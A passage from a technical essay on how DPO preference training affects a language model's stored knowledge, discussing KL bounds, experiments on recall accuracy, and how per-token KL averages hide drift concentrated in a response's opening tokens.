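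$$\big|\,\pi(A \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)\,\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a correct answer can change by at most 10 percentage points when the KL is 0.02 nats. The limit is 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer rules out any change. These limits depend on the KL of the whole response, which reaches 2 nats after 25 tokens at 0.08 nats per token.

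The inequality limits changes in what the model writes, so applying it to the knowledge stored in the weights requires an assumption. A model can stop giving a fact in response to one prompt and still produce it when asked in another way. The inequality also applies only to prompts on which the KL is known. Averaging it over a set of prompts limits the average change on that set, but a low KL on requests for advice does not limit how much the answers to mathematics questions can change. Inferring that those answers changed little requires evidence that drift on one kind of prompt predicts drift on others, as Shenfeld and colleagues report for new tasks.

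A trained policy may also go well past the optimum to which the first bound applies. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 articles, then used preference training to help it recall them. In each pair, the winning response was the reference answer to a question, and the losing response was the model's own answer. Before preference training, the model answered 56.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly. Accuracy fell late in preference training, and the table gives the accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end.

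| Learning rate | DPO, best and final | Style-debiased DPO, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.8%, 47.0% | 56.6%, 50.6% |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 56.0%, 54.6% | 59.2%, 58.0% |
| $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 56.5%, 56.3% | 58.0%, 57.2% |

At the highest learning rate, both methods dropped about six points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. Halving the rate reduced the drop to little more than one point. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that too much training endangers stored knowledge more than the shape of the loss function does. This supports limiting how far training goes, but the bound would not have predicted the drop, since it covers only the ideal policy.

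### What training pushes down matters too

The two columns of the table differ because about two thirds of the losing responses were factually correct. They lost only because the reference answer was the designated winner, and they differed from it mainly in length and wording. Standard DPO makes these responses less likely, along with the wrong ones. Style-debiased DPO uses a judge model to find these pairs and reverses their preference, weighting them so that the pressure on style cancels out at the start of training. If a third of the losing responses are wrong, each reversed pair gets half the weight of an ordinary pair.

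On a second dataset, about facts that change over time, 85 percent of the losing responses were correct. Standard DPO lowered the share of correct answers from 88.5 to 73.8 percent, while the debiased version raised it to 98.2 percent. These results come from a single seed, but the same contrast appeared with two other base models. Whether training damages or improves recall can therefore depend on the direction in which it moves the policy, which KL does not measure.

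General abilities changed little, unlike recall of the articles. Yamamoto and Kawahara averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Preference training with the debiased loss accounted for only 11 percent of the total fall in this average from the original model to the final one. The rest came from the earlier stage of training on synthetic text about the articles. Other preference losses had similarly small effects. Half of the preference data was general-purpose pairs meant to prevent forgetting. These probably helped, but no run omitted them, so the size of their effect is unknown.

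### What an average over tokens hides

Most of these KL values are averages over the tokens of a response, but Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured the divergence at each position. Using 1,000 instructions from two datasets, they compared a Llama-3 model trained with several rounds of DPO with the fine-tuned checkpoint where its preference training started. At each position in the response, they sampled 1,000 next tokens from the DPO model and averaged their log-ratios. The divergence was high over the first tokens and fell considerably as the response went on.

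This pattern concerns early positions in a response, not early steps in training. Qi and colleagues compared two finished models, so their curve does not show when the difference arose. All of a policy's drift on opening tokens could occur in the last hundred training steps. A slow, smooth KL curve over training could also come from a change confined to the first sentence of the response.

Suppose a policy has a KL of 1.2 nats at each of the first 10 tokens and 0.01 at each of the remaining 290. Its average is about 0.05 nats per token, the same as for a policy that differs slightly at every token. If the first policy then writes 600 tokens instead of 300, with the extra tokens also at 0.01, its average drops to 0.03, although its openings differ from the reference's as much as before. Preference training often makes responses longer, so a per-token average can level off or fall while the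 policy is still moving away from the reference.

KL can be low late in a response even if the reference would have written different text on its own, because each comparison takes the response so far as given. If the DPO model opens with a step-by-step plan, those early tokens determine what kind of response follows. Given that opening, the reference will also continue the plan, and the two models' predictions will match from then on.

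This may matter especially for short answers. The labels in Yuan's routing task are three to six tokens long, so the whole answer falls in the part of the response where Qi and colleagues found the most drift. That could be one reason routing performance declined most, but nobody has measured KL by position on routing prompts.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the later drift contributes much to quality. They generated the first tokens of each response with the DPO model and the rest with the reference. This gave a better trade-off between reward-model score and KL than blending the two models at every position. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on only the first part of each response. Training on the first half gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.9 percent for training on complete responses and 21.5 percent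 before training. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1 percent. They warn that this kind of alignment may improve scores without bringing the model closer to what people want.

Neither experiment tested mathematics or other tasks where a single error late in a response spoils the result. On such tasks, accuracy can fall even when the KL is very low at every position. Suppose the reference makes a fatal error at one token in 10,000 and the trained policy at 21 in 10,000. The KL is about 0.004 nats per token, far below any value in Yuan's table. Over a 200-token solution, the share of correct answers falls from 98 percent to 66 percent.
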